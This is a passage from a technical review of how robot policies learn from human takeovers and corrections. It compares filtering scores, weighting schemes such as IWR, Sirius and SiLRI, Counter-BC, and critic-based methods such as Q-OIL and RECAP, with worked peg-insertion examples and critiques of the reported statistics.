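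In this comparison, CUPID did worse than no filtering on three of the four datasets, although Agia and colleagues had found that it matched or beat DemInf on Robomimic, so the ranking of methods seems to depend heavily on the set-up. The spectral filter may mostly be removing long demonstrations, rather than selecting for smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power of a signal equals its length times the sum of its squared values. Unless the code corrects for length, which the published formulas do not, a demonstration that lasts twice as long scores about four times as high, however smooth it is. Removing long demonstrations would work well for Layman2, where novices recorded long stretches of trial and error.

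The score still helped on a real arm. Five older adults each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. Sojib and colleagues used these to fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. Dropping the worst 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, measured across 20 attempts per person.

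Quality scores can also favour the wrong strategy. In a test by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of its demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and placed. The researchers then shifted the bin's weight so that sliding became unreliable, and the policy failed every time. CUPID linked those failures to the sliding demonstrations, and filtering with it raised success to 84–88%. DemInf gave the pick-and-place demonstrations lower scores because they were more varied, so the policy trained on the data it selected kept sliding. A score like DemInf's could also mark down an operator's corrections when they follow a different strategy from the robot's, because they make the dataset less predictable even when they are the better choice.

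### Scoring a takeover instead of a demonstration

All four scores are less reliable on takeovers than on demonstrations, which start from an ordinary position and proceed to success. A takeover usually starts after progress has stalled, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, and often begins with hesitation.

In the peg example, a two-second segment covers 20 steps. The operator's first correction, at step 50, belongs to 20 such segments, and 19 of them start while the robot is drifting or jammed. The correction's progress score therefore mostly measures the robot's failure, and the discounted sum lowers it further because of earlier steps. Lifting the peg also makes the scene look like an earlier point in the attempt. The classifier was trained only on pairs of frames in forward order and has no bin for backward movement, so it will probably put the lift in the lowest bin. Zhang and colleagues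 say the method assumes steady progress and mostly good data. Corrections often violate both assumptions.

The other scores have different problems:

- SAL needs a reasonably long recording. The 15 corrections at 10 steps a second give only seven frequencies above zero, too few to separate tremor from a deliberate change of direction. The push past the hole could also be perfectly smooth.
- DemInf rewards pauses. Hejna and colleagues warn that a robot that stands still is highly predictable, and they recommend removing pauses before scoring. An operator who hesitates after taking over would otherwise improve her score.
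- CUPID needs to know whether the *policy* succeeded. If the operator rescues the attempt, a return of 1 gives the robot's bad steps credit for a success they did not cause. The trainer would have to score unassisted attempts only, or count every takeover as a failure.

The best evidence that filtering can work on takeover data comes from Zhang and colleagues. They used 1,500 attempts from Sirius-Fleet, a system that requests human help when a learned model predicts failure. Deleting 7.9% of the data with their method raised average success over eight real tasks by a reported 32.9 points, from about 48% to 80%. Deleting the same share at random gave about 45%, and DemInf, which deletes whole attempts, gave about 59%. On Robomimic, where quality differs mainly between operators, DemInf did slightly better than their method. Scoring small pieces therefore seems to matter most when an attempt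 contains both good and bad steps.

However, the progress filter does not account for all of the improvement. On its own it reached 64%, while the near-duplicate filter, which does not assess the quality of corrections, reached 63%. The dataset also mixes the robot's own steps with human ones, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the deleted steps came from each. Stalled steps are common in the pre-takeover segment, so the progress filter may have helped mainly by deleting the robot's mistakes. HG-DAgger never imitates those steps, so adding the filter to it should produce a smaller gain.

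### Filters made for corrections

Little work from 2025 and 2026 filters corrections specifically, and the methods that do are crude. In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep an attempt only if its total reward reaches a threshold, then train a VLA to reproduce the actions in the attempts they keep. They intend this rule to keep poor corrections out of the training data, and report that their method beat both imitation and reinforcement learning baselines on three real-world tasks.

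The rule catches rescues that end in failure, but it would accept the whole peg attempt because the peg seats at step 75. The policy would then copy both the push past the hole and the 20 steps of drifting and jamming. Lu and colleagues record corrections at a higher rate than the robot's own steps, which reduces the jam's influence but increases the overshoot's.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of a fleet of 96 robots, filters samples by training loss. After finding unusually high losses in 5 to 10% of samples, the researchers dropped the samples in each batch whose loss exceeded both a chosen quantile and a fixed minimum. The loss measures how far the human's action is from what the policy would have produced. But people take over because the policy's action was wrong, so a high loss can come from either a human error or a correction the policy needs to learn. The paper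 cautions that a high loss does not show that the human was wrong.

Operators can also do the filtering themselves. In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), they leave rejected correction attempts out of the training set and add accepted ones untrimmed. The final sets for its two pushing tasks held only 113 and 128 seconds of human control, little enough to review easily by hand. *ARMADA* (2025) rewinds the robot to an earlier point in the attempt while a person resets the scene, so the correction need not start from a jam. The peg operator would then show how to approach the hole properly, but the dataset would contain no example of freeing a jammed peg.

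### What a filter throws away

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues object that offline filtering may discard valuable exploratory data. How much this matters depends on the learner. Behaviour cloning copies whatever remains, so deleting steps 50 to 57 removes a bad example, the push past the hole, but also the lift that freed the peg. A filter that scores each step separately could keep the lift, but only if its score distinguishes a necessary retreat from a mistake.

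Deleting a bad segment hurts a learner with a critic more. With a sparse reward, the value of success spreads backward through the replay buffer one transition at a time. The recorded path from the jam to the seated peg passes through the overshoot, so deleting steps 50 to 57 disconnects the jam from the success in this attempt. The critic must then learn from other attempts that a jammed peg is recoverable. It also loses the evidence that pushing too far left wastes time. For such a learner, reducing the weight of doubtful corrections is safer than deleting them because it keeps the path intact.

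## Weighting corrections by source and by the human's consistency

The earliest schemes weighted samples only by source, so every correction counted the same, even doubtful ones. SiLRI (state-wise Lagrangian reinforcement learning from suboptimal interventions), proposed by Zhao and colleagues, sets how strongly the human's example influences the policy in each state, based on how consistently people act there.

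### Weights fixed by the type of data

HG-DAgger trains only on human actions. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that a policy retrained this way can behave quite differently from its predecessor and fail in new places. Their remedy, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the robot's own steps as an anchor. Each training batch draws equally from the corrections $D_I$ and the robot's steps $D_R$, and the policy minimises

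$$\|\pi(s_I)-a_I\|^2+\|\pi(s_R)-a_R\|^2 .$$

Equal batches give each correction $|D_R|/|D_I|$ times the weight of a robot step. Mandlekar and colleagues favour corrections because takeovers cluster at bottlenecks, the points in a task where only a precise sequence of actions makes progress. They also offer a derivation, in which the human chooses the training distribution $q$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log R(\tau)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\pi}\big),$$

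where $R(\tau)$ is the return of an attempt and $p_\pi$ is the distribution of attempts that the current policy produces. The second term penalises data unlike the policy's own behaviour, which is the argument for keeping robot steps. The derivation does not determine the 50:50 split. They chose it because it worked well across their datasets.

IWR was tested on a simulated arm that operators corrected by moving a smartphone. In a threading task with one operator, IWR reached 87.3% success after three rounds, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 74.7% for mixing all the data without rebalancing. In a coffee-machine task, IWR averaged 87.5% over three operators and HG-DAgger 69.6%. IWR did nearly as well when trained on the data that operators had collected with HG-DAgger (87.3% in threading and 85.6% in the coffee-machine task), so the gain came from the weighting and not from better data.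 All these figures use the best saved version of each policy, so they somewhat overstate how well each method would perform in use.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, refined the scheme in a system called Sirius. They divide the data into demonstrations, corrections, pre-takeover segments and all other robot steps. If type $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the dataset and the trainer wants it to have the share $P^*(c)$, each sample of that type gets the weight

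$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)} .$$

Sirius sets the target share to one half for corrections and zero for pre-takeover segments. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the other robot steps make up the rest. The table applies three methods to an invented dataset of 10,000 samples. (HG-DAgger is also a weighting scheme, one that gives robot steps a weight of zero.)

| Type of data | Samples | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
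|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 3.13 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Corrections | 1,200 | 3.13 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Pre-takeover segments | 800 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 6,000 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The weight depends only on the type, so in the peg example the push past the hole gets the same weight as the move back. Suppose the dataset has five samples with the peg directly above the hole. In four of them the robot lowers the peg without moving sideways, and in the fifth an operator pushes it 2 mm left. Least squares learns the weighted average of the sideways motion, which is 0.4 mm with equal weights, 1.29 mm with IWR and 1.35 mm with Sirius. HG-DAgger trains only on the correction and learns the full 2 mm. If the operator had been right and the robot wrong, the same weighting would have helped the policy by the same amount. Fixed weights therefore help only when corrections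 are usually better than the robot's own steps.

The length of the pre-takeover segment also matters. Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. In the peg example, two seconds is 20 steps, which covers the whole pre-takeover segment. Using 15 steps there would leave steps 30 to 34, where the drift began, in the dataset as ordinary robot behaviour.

Liu and colleagues report that Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. On the real tasks, they trained one policy per method and tested it in 32 attempts. In simulation, success peaked when corrections made up half of the data. Removing the special treatment of any one type of data also lowered success. One operator supplied the corrections for each task, so the study does not test how the weights perform with worse correctors.

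Offline reinforcement learning can derive weights from a learned value function, which could in principle separate good corrections from bad ones. Liu and colleagues found that one such method, implicit Q-learning, did not learn useful values from their data. Every recorded attempt ended in success because the human stepped in when an attempt was going badly, so the data contained little evidence of which actions lead to failure.

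### SiLRI: a permitted deviation for each state

SiLRI keeps a critic, as HIL-SERL does, and adds a limit on how far the policy may stray from the human. The limit is tight where people act consistently and loose where they do not:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|\le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)\ \text{ for every } s .$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted reward and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's mean action. A separate network, the *behaviour policy* $\beta$, predicts a normal distribution over the human's actions in each state. Its mean is $\beta(s)$, and $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is its standard deviation averaged over the action dimensions. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much deviation each unit of spread allows.

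Training runs as follows:

1. The operator gives 20 demonstrations, and the behaviour policy trains on them for 500 steps by maximising the likelihood of the human's actions.
2. The robot practises under supervision, and its data goes into two replay buffers as in HIL-SERL.
3. After every 50 new human actions, the behaviour policy trains for another 50 steps. More frequent training can shrink its standard deviation almost to zero, which would tighten the limit everywhere.
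4. Each learning step takes 128 transitions from each buffer and updates the critic, the policy and a third network that outputs a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda(s)\ge 0$.

A Lagrange multiplier acts as a price for breaking a constraint. In SiLRI each state has its own price, which enters the policy's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big(-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2\Big)\right].$$

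With $\lambda(s)=0$ the policy simply follows the critic, and with a very large $\lambda(s)$ it copies the human's average action. The fraction in front keeps the updates from becoming too large when the multiplier grows. The multiplier has its own loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[-\lambda(s)\big(\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2-\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)-c\big)\Big],$$

with $\kappa=6$, the number of continuous action dimensions, and $c=0.1$ as extra slack. Minimising this loss raises $\lambda(s)$ when the squared distance exceeds the allowance $\kappa\sigma_\beta(s)+c$ and lowers it otherwise. The multiplier network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others, because fast learning made it grow out of control.

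In the peg task, with actions scaled from −1 to 1, the operator moves almost the same way each time she carries the peg across the table ($\sigma=0.02$), but her motion varies a lot when the peg touches the rim ($\sigma=0.25$). If the action with the highest critic value is 0.8 from her average action in both states, and the value falls in proportion to the squared distance from that highest-valued action, the policy settles $0.8/(1+\lambda)$ from her average.

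| | Carrying the peg | Touching the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of human actions, $\sigma$ | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Allowed squared distance, $6\sigma+0.1$ | 0.22 | 1.60 |
| Squared distance with $\lambda=1$ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Final multiplier | 0.71 | 0 |
| Final distance from the human's average | 0.47 | 0.80 |

If both multipliers start at 1, both fall, because the policy is within its allowance in both states. The downward push is 24 times stronger at the rim (1.44 against 0.06), where the multiplier falls to zero and the critic alone determines the policy. In the other state, the multiplier stops at 0.71, where the squared distance equals the allowance, and the policy remains a compromise between the human and the critic.

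The implementation does not quite match the constraint, which compares a distance with a standard deviation, because the multiplier's loss compares a *squared* distance with a standard deviation. In the carrying state, the constraint as written would let the policy stray by only 0.12 instead of 0.47, and the multiplier would have to rise to about 5.7 to keep it there. The code is looser than the stated constraint when $\sigma$ is below about 0.18, and tighter above. It also distinguishes less sharply between states, since the operator's spread is 12.5 times larger at the rim but the allowed distance is only 2.7 times larger. Even when the human is perfectly consistent, the code allows the policy a margin of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$.

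The paper's appendix uses yet another version, which compares the squared distance with the *squared* standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues derive it from a limit $\epsilon$ on the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The last step of their proof wrongly replaces an upper bound with a smaller number, but the conclusion still holds if their constant is changed to $2\epsilon$. These slips do not invalidate the experiments, but anyone reimplementing SiLRI should take the allowance from the loss, because the robots in the experiments used that version.

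### What SiLRI achieved on real arms

Zhao and colleagues trained SiLRI on eight tasks (nine in the ICML 2026 version) with two robot arms, a Franka and a UR5. The tasks included closing a trash bin, inserting a USB plug and folding a rag. They compared SiLRI with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, a method that fine-tunes a VLA with a mixture of Q-learning and behaviour cloning. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished without help.

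The operators worked from a written procedure. They were to complete the task themselves in the first three to five episodes, and after that to let the robot explore when it strayed badly. If it strayed twice in the same place, they were to take over earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, they were to give a complete demonstration. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a guideline that nobody could follow exactly. The corrections may therefore have been clumsy, but their timing was more disciplined than that of an untrained operator.

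Zhao and colleagues report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. When opening a cabinet, SiLRI took about 15 minutes, ConRFT about 10 minutes longer, and HIL-SERL about 20 minutes longer. The curves average success over the last ten episodes, so 90% means nine successes out of ten. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has a 15% chance of reaching that mark in any given window. Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs for these curves, so the timings for single tasks are uncertain, although the advantage appears on several tasks.

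HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement learning methods in the first ten minutes, which surprised Zhao and colleagues. They attribute this to the size of the workspace. Objects could move by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier studies, and the robot could turn its hand freely. A learner that depends on a critic must explore this space before its value estimates are useful, whereas a cloned policy can use the human's actions immediately.

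The early lead did not last on tasks where people made many poor corrections. The clearest case is hanging a decorative Chinese knot, which is hard because the knot is soft and the hook is small. SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its dataset. The table gives successes in 15 test attempts after training. The second number in each cell is for attempts in which someone moved the object while the robot was working.

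| Method | Close trash bin | Push-T | Chinese knot | Pick up spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 14 / 1 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 13 / 4 |
| HIL-SERL | 14 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 |
| ConRFT | 15 / 7 | 7 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 9 |
| SiLRI | 15 / 14 | 10 / 7 | 15 / 8 | 13 / 12 |

Without disturbances, SiLRI clearly beat HG-DAgger only on the knot task (Fisher's exact test, $p\approx 0.006$). On the other three tasks, the two methods differed by at most two successes in 15 attempts. With disturbances, SiLRI succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts and HG-DAgger in only 13. Much of SiLRI's advantage may therefore be in recovering from situations that the human's corrections did not cover.

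HIL-SERL and ConRFT probably scored zero on the knot more because of the wide workspace than because of the quality of the corrections. Zhao and colleagues say that tight limits on the robot's movement are crucial for both methods. SiLRI succeeded much less often on the knot when someone moved it, mainly because the gripper did not close. Zhao and colleagues had trained the gripper by plain behaviour cloning, so the critic had no influence on it.

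Three ablations on the trash-bin task each changed one part of the method. Removing the critic's term sharply reduced success. Without the imitation term, the policy became about as good as with the full method but took about 13 minutes longer. With the multiplier fixed at 0.5, the policy learned as quickly as with the full method but got worse later, when more poor corrections came in.

That last result supports changing the weight during training, but it does not show that each state needs its own weight. The published curves show only the multiplier's average over a batch, which rises above 1 at the start and settles near 0.3. A single weight for all states that changed in the same way might have worked as well, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one. Either way, a learned multiplier has a practical advantage because the right balance depends on the scale of the reward, so a fixed weight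 needs retuning whenever the reward changes.

The Push-T comparison between the skilled and the unskilled operator is the only direct test of correction quality. SiLRI averaged about 74% success between 50 and 60 minutes into training, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. Each method had two training runs, one per operator, which is too few to give a meaningful confidence interval or to separate the operator's skill from ordinary variation between runs.

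### Does inconsistency mean poor quality?

Because spread is an imperfect sign of quality, SiLRI can keep the policy close to a mistake that the operator makes consistently. Suppose the operator who carries the peg with a spread of 0.02 always pushes too far left, and the critic has correctly learned that the best action is 0.8 from her average. The policy still settles only 0.47 from her average, and more experience will not move the policy further because the allowance depends only on her spread. The loose implementation helps in this case, since the constraint as written would stop the policy at 0.12.

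Variation between two good strategies causes less trouble. Suppose half the operators move the peg left by 0.5 at some point, half move it right by 0.5, and they agree closely on everything else ($\sigma=0.02$ in the other five dimensions). The normal distribution has its mean at zero, an action nobody took. The average spread is 0.1, which allows a distance of 0.84, so both strategies are allowed and the critic can choose between them. But early in training, while the multiplier is high, the policy is pulled toward this mean, which is useless. The allowance also applies in every direction, so disagreement about left and right lets the policy press down much harder than any operator did.

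The spread also doesn't reflect variation in gating, the human's decision about when to intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames, a third of a second, from one viewing to another.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, by Sagheb and Losey, includes two baselines that favour consistent actions, and their results against plain behaviour cloning were mixed. *Weighted-BC* learns a score for each state that is high where demonstrators agree. *BCND* weights each recorded action by the probability that the previous version of the policy gave it, which favours common actions. Weighted-BC did much worse than plain behaviour cloning on a simulated road crossing and a pole-balancing task, but better on a car-racing task and slightly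 better on Robomimic's can task. BCND was about level with plain behaviour cloning on road crossing and pole balancing, and better on the car-racing and can tasks.

When a real robot arm learned air hockey from 20 people, the Weighted-BC policy stayed close to where it started and often missed the puck. This may be because people agree most when they hold still, so a score for agreement favours doing nothing. Sagheb and Losey add that Weighted-BC is a simplified version of ILEED, which needs to know who gave each demonstration, so these results may understate what ILEED can do.

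BCND did best on simulated teachers who chose the right action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Consistency is a good guide in this case because the most common action is correct and the errors vary. A tired or distracted corrector may make errors like these, but one who misjudges depth on a screen will make the same error each time.

*OHP-RL* (2026) also uses state-dependent weighting, but it treats a takeover as evidence that the human prefers one behaviour to another, rather than treating the human's action as a target. A gate for each state controls when and how strongly that preference affects learning. In tests on three contact-rich tasks with a Franka arm, the method learned faster and required less human effort than earlier approaches.

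### Learning from actions near those the human took

Sagheb and Losey's Counterfactual Behavior Cloning (Counter-BC) assumes that each recorded action $a$ is a nearby intended action plus an error. For each record, it considers a set $C(s,a)$ of *counterfactual* actions, all those within a radius $\Delta$ of $a$. Without rating the human's actions, it lets the policy pick the counterfactual that makes the whole dataset simplest to explain.

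The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\ \sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}-\tilde\pi(a'|s)\,\log\pi(a'|s),\qquad \tilde\pi(a'|s)=\frac{\pi(a'|s)}{\sum_{z\in C(s,a)}\pi(z|s)} .$$

Before training, the algorithm samples candidate actions around each recorded action. At every training step, it computes the current policy's probability of taking each candidate, rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, and uses them as imitation weights. Candidates that are already likely gain the most, so the policy concentrates on one action inside the radius. Sagheb and Losey show that the loss equals the entropy of $\tilde\pi$ plus the KL divergence between $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi$. The entropy term favours concentrating probability on one action, and the divergence term penalises probability outside the radius. With $\Delta=0$, the only candidate is the recorded action, so the method reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning.

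The benefit comes from comparing neighbouring states. Suppose the operator's hand shakes, and she moves the peg 0.3 to the left at one position and 0.3 to the right a fraction of a millimetre away. A flexible network trained by behaviour cloning can fit both records and learn to zigzag. With $\Delta=0.4$, the first record allows sideways motions from −0.7 to 0.1 and the second allows −0.1 to 0.7, so moving straight ahead fits both. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the policy is likely to learn to move nearly straight.

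SiLRI and Counter-BC both let the policy deviate from the human's action by up to some distance. Within that distance, SiLRI selects the action with a critic, and Counter-BC selects it by preferring a simple, definite answer. Counter-BC therefore needs no reward, practice on the robot or labels, but it cannot detect an error that all the operators share. If every operator pushes the peg left by 0.5, the policy learns to push left by about 0.5, because that is already a simple explanation of their actions.

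Twenty people supplied data for most of the tests. In the air-hockey experiment, each steered the arm with a joystick for two minutes. Sagheb and Losey trained every method 50 times from scratch, on datasets of 200 to 3,200 recorded steps. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than plain cloning, Weighted-BC and BCND ($p<0.001$ for each) and needed less time per hit. On the Robomimic can task, its success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than plain cloning's. Training took about five times as long.

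Choosing the radius is the main difficulty. Sagheb and Losey scale actions to a unit sphere and recommend a radius from 0.2 for skilled teachers to 0.5 for novices. In their tests, too large a radius removed necessary detail and could make the policy worse than plain cloning. The radius is also the same in every state, but an operator may be precise in free space and clumsy at the rim.

The tests of the method used complete demonstrations, not takeovers. Takeovers are likely to cause two problems. First, the push past the hole lasts several steps in the same direction, so it looks more like an intended movement than a hand tremor. Second, a simpler explanation would become available only if other takeovers contradicted the push at nearly the same position.

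The other problem arises when the corrector's strategy differs from the robot's. Sagheb and Losey expect Counter-BC to collapse to one of several strategies, which would be acceptable for the peg, where either strategy works. But the calculation that cancels noise from a shaking hand can also cancel a deliberate choice. If one strategy moves 0.3 left at some point and the other moves 0.3 right, a radius of 0.4 permits the straight path between them, which may lead into the obstacle that both were avoiding. To rule that out, the radius must be smaller than half the distance between the two actions.

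## Letting the task reward overrule the human

SiLRI limits how far the critic can move the policy away from the human's actions. A learner without that limit can follow the task reward whenever it conflicts with those actions. This works only if the learner's value estimates are accurate, and they are inaccurate early in training.

### How a critic ranks a correction below the robot's own action

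Suppose the peg passes directly over the hole at step 54, while the operator is still pushing left. If she lowered it there, as the robot does from step 65, it would seat ten steps later. With a discount of 0.99, lowering is worth $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$. One more push to the left adds about two steps, so pushing is worth $0.99^{12}\approx 0.89$. The critic's update does not depend on who chose an action, so once the replay buffer holds enough examples of both, the critic assigns the operator's push a slightly lower value than lowering, and the policy learns to lower the peg.

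The critic can easily get a difference of 0.02 wrong, particularly early in training. Under a sparse reward, it can't learn which actions lead to success until some attempts succeed, and the value of a success must then propagate back to the takeover, 25 steps earlier in the peg attempt. The slowly updated copy of the critic delays this further. With Teegavarapu and colleagues' settings for Q-OIL, the copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the current critic at each update, so it needs about 140 updates to move halfway.

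Untried actions are a second source of error. The critic can only estimate their values, and the policy update favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to select actions whose values the critic overestimates. The error shows up only when the robot tries them, which takes time on a real arm.

Teegavarapu and colleagues saw this drawback in 48 training runs in which four people supervised simulated arms on two Robomimic tasks. Each of six methods trained for 8,000 steps on lifting a cube and 12,000 steps on putting a can in its place. Q-OIL did best of the six. HIL-SERL, which relies entirely on the critic, did not learn either task in that time, and HG-DAgger learned something but copied the flaws in the corrections.

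### Q-OIL: a bonus for trying what the human did

Q-OIL (Q-optimistic intervention learning) treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. It pays the learner a small extra reward for actions the human took, and leaves it to the task reward to show whether they were any good. It works like this:

1. The robot practises under supervision. Every transition goes into a main buffer $D_\pi$, with a bonus $b$ attached if the human was in control and zero otherwise. The human's states and actions also go into a second buffer, $D_{\text{int}}$.
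2. A *task critic* $Q_{\text{TD}}$ learns from the task reward alone, as HIL-SERL's critic does.
3. An *optimistic critic* $Q_{\text{Opt}}$ learns from the task reward plus the bonus, but takes the value of the next state from the task critic. Its target is $r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human acted}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')]$.
4. The policy moves toward actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a small imitation term:

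$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{Opt}}(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{int}}}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big],\qquad \lambda=0.1 .$$

When $b=0$, the two critics have the same target, and the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections, a combination the paper calls BC+RL.

The second critic is there to stop the bonus from leaking backward. A single critic that learned from the bonus and also supplied its own next-state values would add the bonuses up. With a bonus of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, ten corrected steps in a row would be worth

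$$0.1\times\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99}\approx 0.96,$$

almost as much as the reward of 1 for success. Getting into trouble and being corrected would pay nearly as well as doing the task. The peg operator corrects for 15 steps, which comes to 1.40.

The table lists the values of several actions in the peg attempt with these settings. The values are for a policy that has learned to reproduce the corrected actions, as the bonus encourages. Until the policy learns this, less of the bonus reaches earlier steps.

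| Action | Task reward only | Single critic with bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean descent from step 30, seated at step 45 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Drift to the right at step 30 | 0.64 | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| Pressing on the rim at step 49 | 0.77 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| Operator's lift at step 50 | 0.78 | 2.18 | 0.88 |
| Operator's last correction at step 64 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

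The single critic assigns the drift twice the value of a clean descent because the drift leads to a human takeover. In Q-OIL, the bonus only raises the value of corrected actions, by 0.1 each, and the drift keeps its low value.

Teegavarapu and colleagues show the bonus leaking in a toy 20-by-20 grid, where an agent learns to reach a goal with help from an imperfect expert. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two, the values rose toward the goal and the agent reached it. They also varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on the Robomimic tasks, with a simulated corrector. As the bonus grew, success fell with one critic but stayed about the same with two.

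### How long the bonus lasts

The bonus has no schedule, but Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that it fades on its own, because training samples batches uniformly from the main buffer and the share of bonus transitions in them falls as takeovers become rare. They conclude that the optimistic critic ends up equal to the task critic and leaves no lasting bias.

The value a critic learns for an action depends on the average target for that action, however rarely the action appears in a batch. If only the operator ever pushes left above the hole, the push keeps its full bonus indefinitely. The bonus wears off when the robot makes the same push on its own, because those transitions carry no bonus and lower the average.

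The default bonus of 0.025 raises the value of pushing from 0.89 to 0.91, just above lowering at 0.90, so the policy tries pushing. If the operator has pushed there three times, the average bonus drops to 0.015 after the robot has pushed twice, and lowering again has the higher value. The reward therefore overrules the operator only after the robot has tried her action. Trying it first seems reasonable when she is right about half the time or more.

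The imitation term's weight stays at 0.1 throughout training, so it keeps pulling the policy toward the recorded corrections even after the bonus has gone. Reducing the weight over time would probably work better when the corrections are likely to be consistently bad.

The same bonus also has a larger effect farther from the goal. Twenty steps away, a bonus of 0.025 lets a correction outrank an action that is up to three steps quicker. At 200 steps away, where values are much smaller, the correction can outrank an action about 20 steps quicker. For its VLA experiments, the paper used a bonus of 0.1 and a discount of 0.97. With these settings, even a perfect action more than 76 steps from the goal has a value below the bonus, so the optimistic critic ranks any corrected action at that distance above any uncorrected one. Long tasks call for a smaller bonus or a discount closer to 1.

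The sweep's flat result is a little surprising, since a bonus of 0.5 should outweigh most differences between actions. Perhaps the robot repeated the corrected actions often enough for the bonus to fade. The simulated corrector, a partly trained policy that succeeded 50 to 70% of the time, may also never have made mistakes that mattered much.

### Q-OIL on real robots

One operator supervised all the training of a Franka arm on three tasks: dropping a pen into a bowl, opening a shirt button and inserting a peg. Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 percentage points above those of the reinforcement learning baselines, with almost 30% less human effort and on average 90% more successes per 1,000 steps. They tested 20 pen positions, 10 attempts at the button and 10 peg positions, so a ten-point gain on either of the last two tasks is one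 more successful attempt.

They also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained VLA on two tasks for a pair of arms. The team first fine-tuned the VLA on 25 demonstrations of each task and then froze it. A small second network learned to adjust the VLA's actions:

$$A_t=A_t^{\text{base}}+\eta\,\pi^{\text{res}}(o_t,A_t^{\text{base}}),$$

where $\eta$ limits the size of the adjustment, to about 0.02 radians per joint. The VLA plans 32 actions at a time, and the small network revises them in groups of eight, using fresh camera images. The bonus and the two critics apply to this network only.

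| Task | Measure | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | full successes | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| | steps under human control in training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | full successes | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| | steps under human control in training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The gap on the backpack task is far too large to be due to chance in the test attempts, but the gap on the pouring task could be (Fisher's exact test, $p\approx 0.18$). Neither comparison accounts for chance differences between training runs. On the backpack task, the paper describes one training run per method, with 36 takeovers for BC+RL and 17 for Q-OIL.

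### RECAP: telling a large policy which actions were good

Q-OIL leaves the large model frozen because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to it directly. Many VLAs produce actions by *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and reshapes it in small steps into a sequence of movements. Such a model cannot readily compute the probability of an action, and standard policy-gradient methods need that probability. The robotics company Physical Intelligence found a way around this. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.6}^*$*, describe a method called RECAP (RL with experience and corrections via advantage-conditioned policies), which turns the critic's judgement into a piece of text that the VLA reads:

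1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert ready to take over. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A value network learns to predict the total future reward from the camera images and the instruction. The reward is −1 per step, 0 at a success and a large negative number at a failure, so for successful attempts the value is minus the number of steps left. The network learns from the totals that actually followed in the data, with no bootstrapping.
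3. Each recorded action gets an *advantage*, the amount by which things went better than the network expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

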